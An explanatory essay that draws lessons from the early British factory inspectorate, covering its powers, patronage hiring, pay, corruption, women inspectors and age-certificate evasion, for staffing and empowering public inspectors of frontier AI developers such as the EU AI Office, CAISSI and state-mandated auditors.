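# What the early factory inspectorates teach about staffing and empowering AI inspectors

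## What was the factory inspectorate, and who inspects AI developers now?

The Factory Inspectorate was a body of salaried British officials who enforced the laws on child labour, working hours and, later, dangerous machinery in factories. Parliament created it in 1833, with four inspectors for about 3,000 textile mills, and by the end of the 1870s its officers were responsible for almost all of British manufacturing. Parliament had passed several factory laws between 1802 and the inspectorate's creation, but it had left enforcement to local people who had other work, and many mill owners largely ignored the laws.

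An inspector here means a public official with legal powers to enter premises, question people, demand records or start proceedings. Governments are now deciding who should check frontier AI developers, the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that build AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Many of the people who check these developers now are not inspectors. Some work for government institutes that test a model only when its developer agrees, and others are private auditors hired by the developer. The factory inspectorate is a useful comparison because Britain tried to regulate mills without inspectors for thirty years before it appointed any. It is also well documented, because Parliament required each inspector to report to the government twice a year.

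### Thirty years without inspectors

The Health and Morals of Apprentices Act of 1802 protected the pauper children whom parishes sent to work in cotton and woollen mills. It limited their work to twelve hours a day. Magistrates, the local and usually unpaid judges who also ran much of county government, were responsible for enforcing the Act. Each year they had to appoint two visitors with no interest in any mill in the county. On paper these visitors had considerable powers. The *Factories Act 1833* later summarised these as the powers to enter a mill whenever they thought fit, report in writing on whether it complied with the law, and order sanitary improvements.

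Innes, in *Origins of the Factory Acts*, describes what a House of Lords committee found in 1819. Magistrates in many counties had appointed visitors at first, but the appointments became less frequent, and the visitors rarely reported. Mill owners increasingly neglected their duty to register their mills. Sir Robert Peel, a cotton manufacturer who had promoted the Act in Parliament, was one of the few who kept registering.

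In 1819 Parliament extended protection to all children in cotton mills, apprentices or not. None could start work before the age of nine, and those under sixteen could work at most twelve hours a day. Magistrates could look into a mill only after two witnesses had sworn that the owner was breaking the law, which meant finding two people willing to accuse a powerful local employer. John Cam Hobhouse, the MP behind the next Act, said in 1825 that the 1819 Act had led to only two prosecutions. His Act let magistrates proceed on their own initiative and compel witnesses to attend, but it still left enforcement to magistrates, as did another Act in 1831.

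Hobhouse was arguing for a bill, and a low number of prosecutions could mean that owners were obeying the law. But Parliament recorded in the *Factories Act 1833* that the earlier laws had failed through evasion, "partly" for want of officers "whose special Duty it was" to enforce them. The 1802 visitors already had the right of entry that reformers usually ask for first, but it made little difference because nobody's living or reputation depended on using it.

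### What the 1833 Act required

A commission of inquiry recommended inspection in 1833, and Parliament passed the new Act on 29 August. It covered mills that used steam, water or other mechanical power to work cotton, wool, flax, silk and similar fibres. Lace mills escaped. The limits depended on age:

| Age | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Under 9 | No employment, except in silk mills |
| 9 to 12 | At most 9 hours a day and 48 a week; no night work; two hours of school on six days a week |
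| 13 to 17 | At most 12 hours a day and 69 a week; no work between 8.30 in the evening and 5.30 in the morning |
| 18 and over | No limit |

The nine-hour limit took effect in stages and did not cover twelve-year-olds until the end of February 1836. Silk mills could work children for ten hours. A water-powered mill that lost time to drought or flood could make up some of it later, so an inspector who found sixteen-year-olds at work at 8:45 in the evening could not tell from the time alone whether the owner was breaking the law. Children's ages were also uncertain because England had no civil registration of births until 1837. The Act relied on a surgeon or physician to certify that a child had the "ordinary Strength and Appearance" of a nine-year-old.

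Each child had to hand the employer a schoolmaster's voucher every week as proof of attending school. Inspectors could set up a school where they thought one necessary, but, as Derek Gillard points out in a note to the text of the Act, Parliament set aside no money for the education it required.

The inspectors' own powers were broad, even by later standards. They could enter any mill while it was working, by day or night, and question anyone in it under oath. A witness who refused to give evidence could go to prison for up to two months. Inspectors could make rules that bound every mill owner, and order owners to keep registers and send in information about their workers. They could also act as magistrates, convicting an owner based on what they had seen themselves and fining him between one and twenty pounds. The owner could appeal only if the charge was forgery.

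Superintendents, the junior officials who came to make most of the visits, could enter a mill's schoolroom and counting-house but had no right to enter the rooms where manufacturing went on. The Crown could dismiss an inspector at will. Because the four inspectors could make rules and might easily produce four different codes, Parliament required them to meet at least twice a year and make their rules as uniform as practicable.

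### How the law changed up to 1878

Parliament revised the system many times. Hutchins and Harrison (1911), in *A History of Factory Legislation*, trace the sequence, of which these are the main steps:

- **1844:** Inspectors lost the power to act as magistrates and most of their power to make rules. Superintendents became sub-inspectors, with a right to enter every part of a factory. Parliament also limited women's hours and required owners to fence dangerous machinery, that is, to guard it so that workers could not be caught in it.
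- **1847:** The Ten Hours Act cut the working day of women and of young people aged 13 to 17 to ten hours.
- **1850:** Parliament fixed the hours between which women and young people could work. This was aimed at the relay system, staggered shifts that made it nearly impossible to tell how long any one worker had been at work. The price was a slightly longer day, of ten and a half hours.
- **1853:** The fixed day was extended to children.
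- **1856:** Parliament relaxed the fencing rules after manufacturers had formed a National Association of Factory Occupiers to oppose them.
- **1860 to 1867:** The law spread to bleach and dye works, lace factories, potteries and then most other large works. A separate Act of 1867 dealt with small workshops.
- **1878:** A single Act replaced the accumulated statutes. Science Museum Group's *Ministry of Labour (H.M. Factory Inspectorate)* dates from it the inspectors' responsibility for almost all manufacturing industry.

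The *Factories Act 1844* took away the inspectors' powers as magistrates and most of their power to make rules, but it made them a department, with a permanent office in London, clerks and an archive. Anyone who opened a factory had to notify that office within a month, so the inspectors knew where the factories were. The Act also gave inspectors and sub-inspectors the same legal protection in their work as magistrates had.

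Parliament in effect tried local enforcement a second time with small workshops. In 1867 it gave their inspection to local sanitary authorities. Hutchins and Harrison record that these authorities failed to take up the work, and in 1871 Parliament transferred it to the factory inspectors. The sanitary authorities were a different kind of body from the visitors of 1802, and the country was much better administered by then, but the result was similar. This makes it harder to blame the first failure on the circumstances of 1802.

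### The EU AI Office

The officials who most closely resemble factory inspectors for AI developers work for the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. These models can do many different tasks and include the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. The rules have applied to newly released models since August 2025. The Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's bulletin. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order a developer to correct a fault or reduce a risk, have a model withdrawn from the market in serious cases, and impose fines. Developers of models released before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

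Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes these powers as a ladder. The Office starts by requesting information, whereas a factory inspector in 1833 could start with a surprise visit at night. If the answers are not enough, the Office moves to evaluation, with outside experts if it wishes. Before it orders anything, it may open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers commitments on a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter there.

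The Office has begun to use its mildest power, the formal request for information. It sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In November the Commission put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after safety incidents at both companies. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

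How far the Office will escalate enforcement is uncertain. It has said that it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", which may be sensible for a new body that still has much to learn from the firms. But several civil society groups point out in an open letter, which Uuk also summarises, that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations and that the EU needs its own capacity to verify them. The groups urge the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, where necessary, with fines and removal from the market.

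### Testing institutes that depend on agreement

Britain and the United States have government bodies that test frontier models, but neither began as an inspectorate. The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It started as a research organisation inside a government department and had no statutory powers, so it relied on developers' permission to test their models.

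The American counterpart began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described the latest change as recent in October. "Super intelligence" here just means AI. President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to use the term (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

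CAISSI is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. According to its official description, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests models for risks such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Its duties also include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, an unusual task for a body that assesses American companies' products. Earlier in 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to test models before release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It also draws on private firms for some of its methods. According to FedScoop, Scale AI worked with the centre on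 a 600-question test of how models handle chemistry that could be used for good or harm.

The centre's position was weak in late 2026. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, found that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said anonymously that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Reuters, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), had already relayed a report of a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Critics fear political interference with the centre's findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more attention and perhaps more money.

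In June 2026 an executive order set up a second federal scheme alongside it, a classified assessment of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the government asks participating developers whose models cross a secret threshold to give it access for up to 30 days before they first release the models to selected partners. The director of the National Security Agency helps set the threshold and makes the final decision on which models cross it, with no outside check. The Federation objects to that arrangement. It resembles the one Parliament ended in 1844, when it stopped factory inspectors from judging breaches of their own rules, although the inspectors had to publish those rules. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had still not released it in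 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### State laws and private auditors

The United States has no federal statute of this kind, so its binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), the state trusts companies to design their own risk management because they hold most of the expertise, but it makes them disclose the evidence for it and empowers government bodies to verify their claims.

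New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

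An auditor is a private third party that examines a developer's safety and security claims, usually under contract. An auditor may know far more about AI than any official, and may see more, but its access comes from the contract or from the developer's legal duty. An auditor who is refused access can complain or resign, but cannot treat the refusal as an offence, as an inspector can. Illinois will make audits compulsory but will not give auditors this power.

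Auditors are about to become much more common. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord's main elements are independent audits and internal controls, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball). It had no deadlines at first, but the companies agreed to some in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

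The certifying surgeon had a role in the mills rather like the auditor's. He was a private practitioner whose certificate the law accepted as proof of a child's age. In 1833 any surgeon or physician in the neighbourhood could issue the certificate, provided that an inspector or magistrate countersigned it. From 1844 inspectors could appoint the surgeons for each district and cancel their appointments, and the *Factories Act 1844* disqualified any surgeon who ran a factory or had a financial interest in one. Parliament thus gave a public official a say in who the private expert was, whereas under the White House accord the company hires the auditor.

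### Four points of comparison

Mills and AI laboratories differ in so many ways that a general likeness proves little. The comparison is more useful when limited to people, information, resistance and sanctions.

The staffing question is who takes the job, at what pay and with what knowledge. Four factory inspectors had thousands of mills to cover, while only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a modern inspectorate could get to know each of them well. But the information is harder for a modern inspector to get. Anyone who got inside a mill at ten at night could see a child working at a spinning machine, whereas a model's dangerous abilities show up only under testing, and the developer does much of the testing.

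Resistance covers open opposition, concealment and capture, in which money, career prospects or social ties draw an inspector towards serving the interests of the firms inspected. Sanctions are the measures an official can take when persuasion fails. The inspector of 1833 could fine an owner personally, and the AI Office can fine a developer or have its model withdrawn. CAISSI, which works by voluntary agreement, cannot impose a comparable penalty on a developer that declines to take part.

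## How were factory inspectors hired, paid and trained?

Ministers filled the four inspectorships of 1833 by patronage, as they did most public posts at the time, giving the jobs to men whom they or their friends knew. Some of the workers who had campaigned for factory laws thought little of the choice. *Corruption and the Public Service Ethos in Mid-Victorian Administration* (Cawood, 2020) quotes a member of the Short-Time Committee in Birstall, Yorkshire, one of the workers' organisations that pressed for shorter hours. This critic called Thomas Howell "a briefless lawyer", Robert Rickards "a broken down merchant" and Robert Saunders "a poor aristocrat", and described Leonard Horner as just the friend of a Lieutenant Drummond.

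### The first four inspectors

The jibe underrated the men's abilities. Howell had been a judge, which was useful in a post that still carried a magistrate's powers. A Whig government appointed Saunders, a Tory, so party loyalty did not decide every appointment. In Rickards's Manchester district, even reputable doctors were too ready to certify children as nine-year-olds to suit the mill owners. Hutchins and Harrison credit Rickards with the remedy, later copied by the other inspectors, of accepting certificates only from surgeons he had chosen. The Home Secretary at first refused to back him.

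Horner, who became the best known of the four, had spent about 25 years as a linen merchant. He was also a serious geologist, and the Royal Society had elected him a Fellow at 28. Martin, in *Leonard Horner*, finds no evidence that factory conditions had particularly concerned Horner before 1833. His last job had been running the new University of London as its Warden. He resigned in 1831, in poor health after a long quarrel with the professors, and went to Bonn to study the geology of the Rhineland.

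In February 1833 Horner wrote to Lord Brougham, the Lord Chancellor, whom he knew from Edinburgh. He had heard the government was planning several measures, and he hoped his friends there would think him qualified to act on one. That spring the government put him on the commission investigating child labour in factories, and in November it offered him an inspectorship. According to Martin, the right to fill the post belonged to another Edinburgh friend, Francis Jeffrey. A newspaper nevertheless called the appointment "Brougham's last job", using "job" to mean a corrupt appointment.

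Horner began with little sympathy for factory laws. In May 1833 he wrote to his daughter from the mills of Gloucestershire that he had never seen so many rosy-cheeked, well-fed children, and that any interference was sure to do harm. He changed his mind in Lancashire, where he moved in 1836. On retiring in 1859 he told the reformer Edwin Chadwick that nine-tenths of the employers of children cared nothing about them. He brought business experience and a habit of careful observation to the post, but he learned about mills by inspecting them.

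Leonard Horner moved to Lancashire because Rickards had resigned through ill health. James Stuart, another of Brougham's Scottish protégés, then took over Scotland, where he enforced the law so gently that people suspected bribery or social influence. Brougham had thus helped to appoint both the most energetic inspector and the weakest. Cawood judges that chance or personal conscience determined whether a man appointed through patronage pursued the public good or his own interests.

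### A salary that had to cover the travel

Each inspector earned £1,000 a year but had to pay for his own travel and lodging, a serious expense in a job that consisted largely of travel. Mill owners who advised the 1833 commission had wanted resident local officials. According to Hutchins and Harrison, the commissioners thought this too expensive and recommended inspectors who would make circuits of the manufacturing districts. This kept the inspectors free of local loyalties, but each extra journey reduced their income.

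Inspectors had to pay their own inn bills but could stay with mill owners for free. In the early years, all four inspectors routinely stayed and dined with mill owners and accepted help such as the use of a carriage. Cawood writes that many mill workers took this as evidence that the inspectors were on the manufacturers' side.

Money was probably only part of the reason. Horner had a private income, and Martin thinks that, as a former businessman, he felt some affinity with the manufacturers he dined with. He still took the Ashworths of Bolton to court in 1837, although he and Henry Ashworth belonged to the same statistical society. Hospitality evidently did not stop him from prosecuting manufacturers, but a mill worker who saw an inspector arrive at the owner's house had no way of knowing that.

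The government was grudging about supplies too. The inspectors had to fight for stationery, and in 1836 Horner went to a printer himself to get the registers that mills were to use to record children's hours.

The superintendents who worked under the inspectors earned far less. As late as 1853, the Home Secretary rewarded a senior superintendent's long and meritorious service by raising his pay to only £350.

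### Superintendents who took money

By December 1836 Horner had five superintendents in Lancashire. He had probably chosen few of them. Cawood infers from the office's minute book that many owed their posts to the Home Secretary's patronage. Within a year two of the five, John Heathcote and Charles Trimmer, had received formal cautions for refusing to carry out Horner's instructions. Heathcote had also been slow to account for fines he had collected from Rylands' mills, and Trimmer appeared to be pocketing fines from a case in Macclesfield. Fines under the Act helped to pay for factory schools. Trimmer lost his post only about ten years later, after a conviction for assault.

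Daniel Webster, a superintendent in Saunders's district, was worse. He quickly became notorious for favouritism and corruption, yet he twice persuaded the Home Secretary to transfer him to another region. The second move put him under Horner in 1839. He lasted less than a year before he was found to have taken money from mill owners, and these "pecuniary obligations" made him unfit to serve. The Home Secretary, Lord John Russell, replaced him with William Miles, who did no work and claimed two weeks' wages when he was dismissed. Russell accepted Horner's own candidate, Woods, only after Miles had gone.

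These cases come mostly from one district, under the inspector who watched his staff most closely, so they are a poor guide to how common dishonesty was across the country. But they do show that Horner's control over his superintendents was weak. He was responsible for their work but could not choose them, and anyone he wanted to dismiss could appeal over his head to the minister who had appointed them.

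### How the inspectors repaired the service

Horner began by sending his remaining superintendents written instructions in August 1837. They were never to claim or accept any part of a penalty "for any purpose whatever", and they were to let it be known that they had no personal interest in bringing a prosecution. People might well have thought otherwise, because the 1802 Act had promised half the fine to whoever informed on an owner.

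Expenses took seven years longer to settle. Horner spent many hours applying to the Home Office for his superintendents' costs, until in 1844 the Home Secretary, Sir James Graham, agreed to a general rule. Superintendents could now reclaim their travel at fixed mileage rates, with twelve shillings for personal expenses when they stayed away from home. In 1864, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, an MP complained that sub-inspectors, as superintendents were by then called, still received twelve shillings when officials in other departments got fifteen or more. The Home Secretary at the time replied that he had no reason to think it too little.

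The *Factories Act 1844* made discipline less dependent on one inspector's energy. It allowed the Home Secretary, or the inspectors with his approval, to issue binding regulations on the duties of inspectors, sub-inspectors and clerks. By 1850 the inspectors had also won government pensions for themselves and their sub-inspectors, and created a higher-paid grade of senior sub-inspector for men who showed "zeal and merits". The service's budget more than doubled between 1834 and the mid-1840s, and reached £11,614 in 1847, while both main political groupings were trying to cut public spending.

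After the patronage appointments of 1833, the inspectorate began to promote from its own ranks. Alexander Redgrave joined in 1844 as chief clerk on Graham's nomination, at £150 a year. He became a sub-inspector in 1847 and a full inspector in 1852, when Saunders died. Robert Baker, one of the five superintendents of 1836, became an inspector in 1858 on Howell's death. The appointment of John Kincaid, a Waterloo veteran who succeeded Stuart in 1850, fell between patronage and promotion. He came from outside, but he had done well as an inspector of prisons, and the other factory inspectors had recommended him.

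The Factory Office had entry examinations by 1856. The Northcote–Trevelyan report of 1853 had proposed examinations for the whole civil service, and a new Civil Service Commission surveyed what each department required. Cawood finds that the Factory Office was among the strictest. It tested candidates for junior posts in ten of the commission's twelve subjects, while its parent department, the Home Office, had "nothing yet fixed". The Factory Office also left out vague requirements such as good moral character, which could be used to hide favouritism. The inspectors refused to add a test of legal knowledge because they feared it would limit candidates to men trained as lawyers.

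In 1859, near the end of his career, Horner angered two successive Home Secretaries by demanding the resignation of a corrupt sub-inspector named Graham without first referring the case to his superiors. Cawood treats Horner's action as a precedent for letting inspectors remove their own staff, although formal disciplinary procedures came only later in the century.

Cawood argues that the Factory Office reformed itself from within, and that this may have mattered as much as the Northcote–Trevelyan report. The dates support the claim of internal reform, since instructions, expenses, pensions and promotion all came before the report or owed little to it. But patronage still affected who was hired. When Horner retired, people with political patrons rushed to apply for his post. A Home Secretary was still nominating candidates for the examination in 1888, and in 1906 the minister still decided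 who could compete. Better terms gave dishonest officials less of an excuse, but they did not end corruption. Graham's case came fifteen years after sub-inspectors gained their expenses.

Pensions also affected who stayed. According to Martin, Horner delayed retiring for about two years because he thought the pension inadequate. He was in his seventies when he retired on £550 a year. A delegation of workers told him that if he had connived at certain employers' practices, he could have retired with a testimonial "of a far more substantial character" than any they could offer.

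### Did factory experience make a better inspector?

In 1856 the Factory Office told the Civil Service Commission that people already familiar with the factory system had made "the worst sub-inspectors". Cawood reads this as a concern about impartiality, but quotes no cases showing what had gone wrong.

By 1878 the Trades Union Congress was urging the government to appoint "practical working men" as inspectors. A large deputation from the trades later told the Home Secretary, Sir William Harcourt, that inspectors came entirely from a class with no practical knowledge of the interests they were meant to protect. Harcourt agreed. According to Hansard, he told the Commons in February 1881 that the examination included Latin, Greek, French, German, Italian and hydrostatics, and that candidates had to be under thirty. Although the office had once resisted a law test for fear of recruiting only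 lawyers, these requirements in practice excluded artisans and almost everyone else without a university education.

Harcourt responded by appointing one man, J. D. Prior, without the examination, under a rule that allowed exceptions for posts needing unusual qualifications. Harcourt called the appointment an experiment and said any extension would depend on how it went. Redgrave, by then chief inspector, gave his "cordial concurrence", although he had been one of the inspectors in 1856.

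The experiment evidently went well enough to continue. Hansard records that in 1887 another Home Secretary, Henry Matthews, said his two latest appointees were working men with practical experience of factory life. But the examination remained an obstacle. In June 1888, also according to Hansard, Matthews told the Commons that one post had been vacant for months because his nominee, who had practical experience of factory work, could not meet all the requirements of a new version of the test. Matthews still thought him fit for the job.

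The two sides were probably talking about different people. In the 1850s a person who knew factories and could also find a patron was more likely to be a manager or an owner's relative than a spinner. Even a spinner might have had a stake in child labour. Hutchins and Harrison cite a survey of seventy Lancashire mills, from the time of the 1833 commission, in which adult workers rather than the mill owners employed about half of those under eighteen. A spinner paid his own child assistants and could produce less without them. The unions of 1881 had in mind working people who had no such interest and could recognise the tricks of the trade. Both sides could be right if experience of factories helps an inspector understand what he sees, and a stake in them makes him reluctant to act on it. The same problem arises in staffing an AI inspectorate, because many people who understand frontier models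 have worked for the companies that build them.

New inspectors learned the practical side of the work from colleagues. The examinations tested general education and, later, some book knowledge of the law. In Hansard (1906), the government's spokesman said that new inspectors gained their "much more important practical knowledge" by doing the work under experienced men. By then the Home Office had moved the examination in factory law and sanitary science to the end of an inspector's first two years, so that it could test what he had learned on the job.

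### How many inspectors were there?

Martin gives the number of sub-inspectors at five dates. The table adds the inspectors above them and the industries that the law covered.

| Year | Sub-inspectors | Inspectors | Total | Industries covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1833 | 8 | 4 | 12 | Textile mills |
| 1845 | 15 | 4 | 19 | Textile mills, with new rules on women's hours and on machinery |
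| 1864 | 20 | 2 | 22 | Also bleach and dye works, lace factories and potteries |
| 1868 | 35 | 2 | 37 | Most large works |
| 1878 | 55 | 1 | 56 | Almost all manufacturing |

With about 3,000 mills in 1833, each of the twelve officials had 250 to look after. Assuming the same number of mills, each had about 160 by 1845. The work was exhausting but feasible at this level. Cawood reports that Horner inspected 596 mills in his first five weeks in Lancashire. That would be about twenty every working day if he worked alone, or three or four each if he shared them with five superintendents.

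After 1860 Parliament added industries faster than the Home Office added staff. *Women in the Factory* (Anderson, 1922) puts the number of factories and workshops in 1896 at 144,000. Even if there were 100 inspectors by then, nearly twice as many as in 1878, each would have had 1,440 workplaces, almost six times as many as in 1833. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the growth in workload, because many of the new workplaces were small workshops that took much less time to inspect than a cotton mill. Even so, inspectors could not have visited all of them frequently.

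Ministers were slow to respond to calls for more inspectors. In 1886 an MP asked whether the staff was large enough, and Matthews answered that the Factory Department had made no official complaint, according to Hansard, although several trades councils had asked for more inspectors. In 1889 a rumour spread that the government would appoint another forty-two. According to Hansard, a Home Office minister called it "absolutely without foundation" and offered two more inspectors, who would go wherever the need was greatest.

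### Four equals and no chief

The 1833 Act created no chief inspector. Each inspector ran his own district and answered only to the Home Secretary. Their duty to meet twice a year was the only means of keeping their practice consistent. The inspectors liked this arrangement and opposed more central control when people around Westminster suggested it in the early 1840s.

The arrangement worked for a quarter of a century because Horner acted as chief without the title. Home Secretaries consulted him before his colleagues when considering new legislation, and Graham called him "the Inspector-General of Factories" in an 1842 letter. Horner had the most important district, and he did more work than the other inspectors. He drafted bills whether or not anyone had asked for them, and gradually persuaded Saunders and Howell to adopt his stricter standards. Martin rules out social rank as the reason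 for his influence, since all the early inspectors were the social equals of ministers.

Horner could not persuade Stuart and had no authority to overrule him. Stuart arranged meetings at the Factory Office when Horner was away, so that the other inspectors would agree to milder decisions. In 1848 he even proposed changing the seating, which was alphabetical and put Horner first and Stuart last. The inspectors drew lots, and Stuart got the first seat while Horner moved to the third.

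The system lost the person who had made it work when Horner retired. Within a month or so, the three remaining inspectors, Kincaid, Redgrave and Baker, proposed that factories stop reporting minor accidents, a change Horner had expressly opposed. The government did not replace Horner. It appointed four extra sub-inspectors, according to Hansard, and after Kincaid died in 1862, Redgrave and Baker were the only full inspectors left.

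Baker and Redgrave fought for years over which of them was senior. Baker had been in the service since at least 1836, eight years before Redgrave arrived as a clerk, but Redgrave had become a full inspector six years before Baker. With two inspectors there was no majority to settle a dispute, and the only person above them was a busy Home Secretary. A Home Office inquiry in 1868 found "great quarrelling and disorganisation in the office" and censured both men. Cawood plausibly blames the careerism that came with promotion from within, but promotion might not have caused such trouble if there had been a higher post for one of them to win.

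The early inspectors made matters worse by keeping decisions to themselves. Horner, not his sub-inspectors, decided when to prosecute. This may have helped against corruption, since a sub-inspector who cannot drop a case has less to offer in return for a bribe. It was manageable with a handful of subordinates but caused frustration and delay with dozens. A Royal Commission criticised the whole structure in 1876 and recommended a single chief inspector, and Redgrave took the post when Baker retired in 1878. Some trade unionists mistrusted him as a "masters' man" with a powerful patron.

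Martin thinks it likely that Horner's success delayed reform by hiding the weakness of the design. The sequence of events fits, since the law was much the same under Horner as under his successors, and the disorder began after he had gone.

### The women inspectors

All the inspectors were men until 1893, although by then factories and workshops employed well over a million women and girls. The campaign for women inspectors began in the unions in 1878, when Emma Paterson, who had founded a league to organise women workers, persuaded the Trades Union Congress to ask for both women and working men as inspectors. Congress repeated the request year after year. Anderson, one of the first women inspectors and later their head, reports that a leading figure in Congress advised colleagues to let the motion pass because "they will never get it".

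Matthews also resisted. In 1891 he told the Commons that having men and women inspect the same district separately would be "a waste of power", according to Hansard. But by then a Royal Commission on Labour had begun to investigate working conditions. It employed four women as assistant commissioners, and their report won high praise. In 1893 a new Home Secretary, H. H. Asquith, appointed the first two women inspectors: May Abraham, who had been one of the four, and Mary Paterson, who knew labour questions in Scotland. Later recruits included two sanitary inspectors and two former clerks to the commission. Their average age at the start was 27.

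Some official witnesses had wanted women only as subordinate assistants, while other campaigners wanted them to have all the duties of a male inspector. The Home Office compromised by giving women full powers but concentrating them on trades that employed women. From 1896 they formed a separate branch under the chief inspector. The branch had five inspectors in 1897, or roughly one for every 280,000 women and girls at work, and 21 in 1914. Matthews's objection was partly right, since Anderson concedes that the branch could not grow much further without "cumbrous dual inspection" of the same factories. The Home Office merged the men's and women's staffs in 1921.

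Women inspectors mainly added testimony from women workers. Inspectors relied on complaints for clues, but officials had told the Royal Commission that women workers brought them practically none. This was partly out of embarrassment. One mill girl wrote that even the women with the courage to complain "shrink from telling a man". After women inspectors were appointed, written complaints to the women's branch rose from 381 in 1896 to 729 in 1901 and 2,025 in 1911.

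Long hours and overtime headed the list for years, followed by sanitary conditions. Many factories had too few lavatories for women, or none that were decent. Employers made arbitrary deductions from wages for fines and supposedly spoiled work, sometimes leaving a woman with less than she could live on, and many pieceworkers could not find out what rate they were earning. Most factories had no woman in any position of authority. In one textile mill, a foreman punished a group of girls by hosing them with filthy water from the mill pond, then made them walk home wet through on a cold March day, some of them for several miles. An onlooker complained, and a woman inspector came and questioned forty of the girls. No factory law covered the foreman's conduct, so the department could only raise it with the mill's head office, which secured a reprimand and an apology.

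Anderson ran the branch for 24 years and was writing its history, so she had good reason to present it well. Complaints also grew because the branch was growing and because, from 1898, a fund supported workers who lost their jobs for giving evidence. But the male officials who said that women hardly ever complained did so before the branch existed, and they had no motive to show that they had missed something.

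The unions had asked for working women as inspectors, for the same reasons they wanted working men. But most of the women the Home Office chose were educated outsiders who had never earned a living in a mill. Workers still confided in them, which suggests that an inspector's knowledge of the trade mattered less here than whether workers were willing to talk to her.

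## How did inspectors find out what happened inside the mills?

Apart from night work, few offences were obvious on a visit. The limits on hours depended on age, so an inspector had to establish how old a worker was and how long that worker had been at work, neither of which he could observe. Parents, surgeons and mill owners produced the documents he could check, and workers risked their jobs by answering his questions. The inspectors spent twenty years finding out how people got round each kind of evidence and persuading Parliament to change the law in response.

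### Getting into the mill

Before 1844, superintendents could read the owner's books but had no right to enter the manufacturing rooms, so they could not compare the books with the people at the machines. Hutchins and Harrison note that this greatly hindered the superintendents.

The *Factories Act 1844* removed that restriction and let inspectors and sub-inspectors enter by day any place they had reason to believe was a factory. They could take a constable and the certifying surgeon with them. Anyone who knowingly delayed them at the door, or tried to hide a child from them, was guilty of obstruction.

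Even with these powers, inspectors could not count on surprising mill owners. In his January 1839 report to the Home Secretary, reproduced in The Peel Web's *Inspectors of Factories*, Horner said that news of an inspector's presence in a neighbourhood spread quickly, and that guilty owners would then "take all means to escape detection". An inspector who stayed with one mill owner could hardly have hidden his arrival from the others. Cawood also quotes Horner's complaint in 1858 that it was very difficult to find a trustworthy constable who was "not under local influence".

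Night work was easier to detect because people outside the mill could see it. Horner told a parliamentary committee in 1840 that competition between manufacturers helped to prevent it, since rivals could see an offender's lit windows. But a neighbour could not tell from the lights whether a ten-year-old had worked eight hours that day or twelve.

Parliament had tried to make this easier to prove. The *Factories Act 1833* made it an offence for an owner to let a child on the nine-hour limit stay longer than that in a room with machinery, or anywhere within the mill's outer walls. The Act exempted places such as schoolrooms and playgrounds open to public view. The inspector still had to prove when the child had arrived, but not that the child had been working.

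### Establishing a child's age

Families had a strong reason to lie about age, because children could not legally work twelve hours a day until they turned thirteen. Hutchins and Harrison cite evidence given to a Commons committee in 1837–38 that demand for children old enough to work the full day had raised their wages from 2s 2d to 4s 8d a week. The spinners who hired children as assistants, and many owners, also wanted them for the whole day, so almost nobody who knew a child's real age gained by revealing it.

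Before civil registration began in 1837, parents offered baptismal certificates to prove their children's ages, or pages from family Bibles that were often obviously altered or forged. The inspectors stopped accepting this evidence and relied on surgeons' certificates, but cow-doctors and dentists signed some of these. The form that Parliament prescribed in 1833 gave a child's name and parentage but no physical description, so an older child could go to the surgeon and a younger one could take the certificate to the mill. Hutchins and Harrison write that one certificate might serve a hundred children in this way. A boy in Glasgow collected certificates from one doctor after another and sold them for a shilling or two each.

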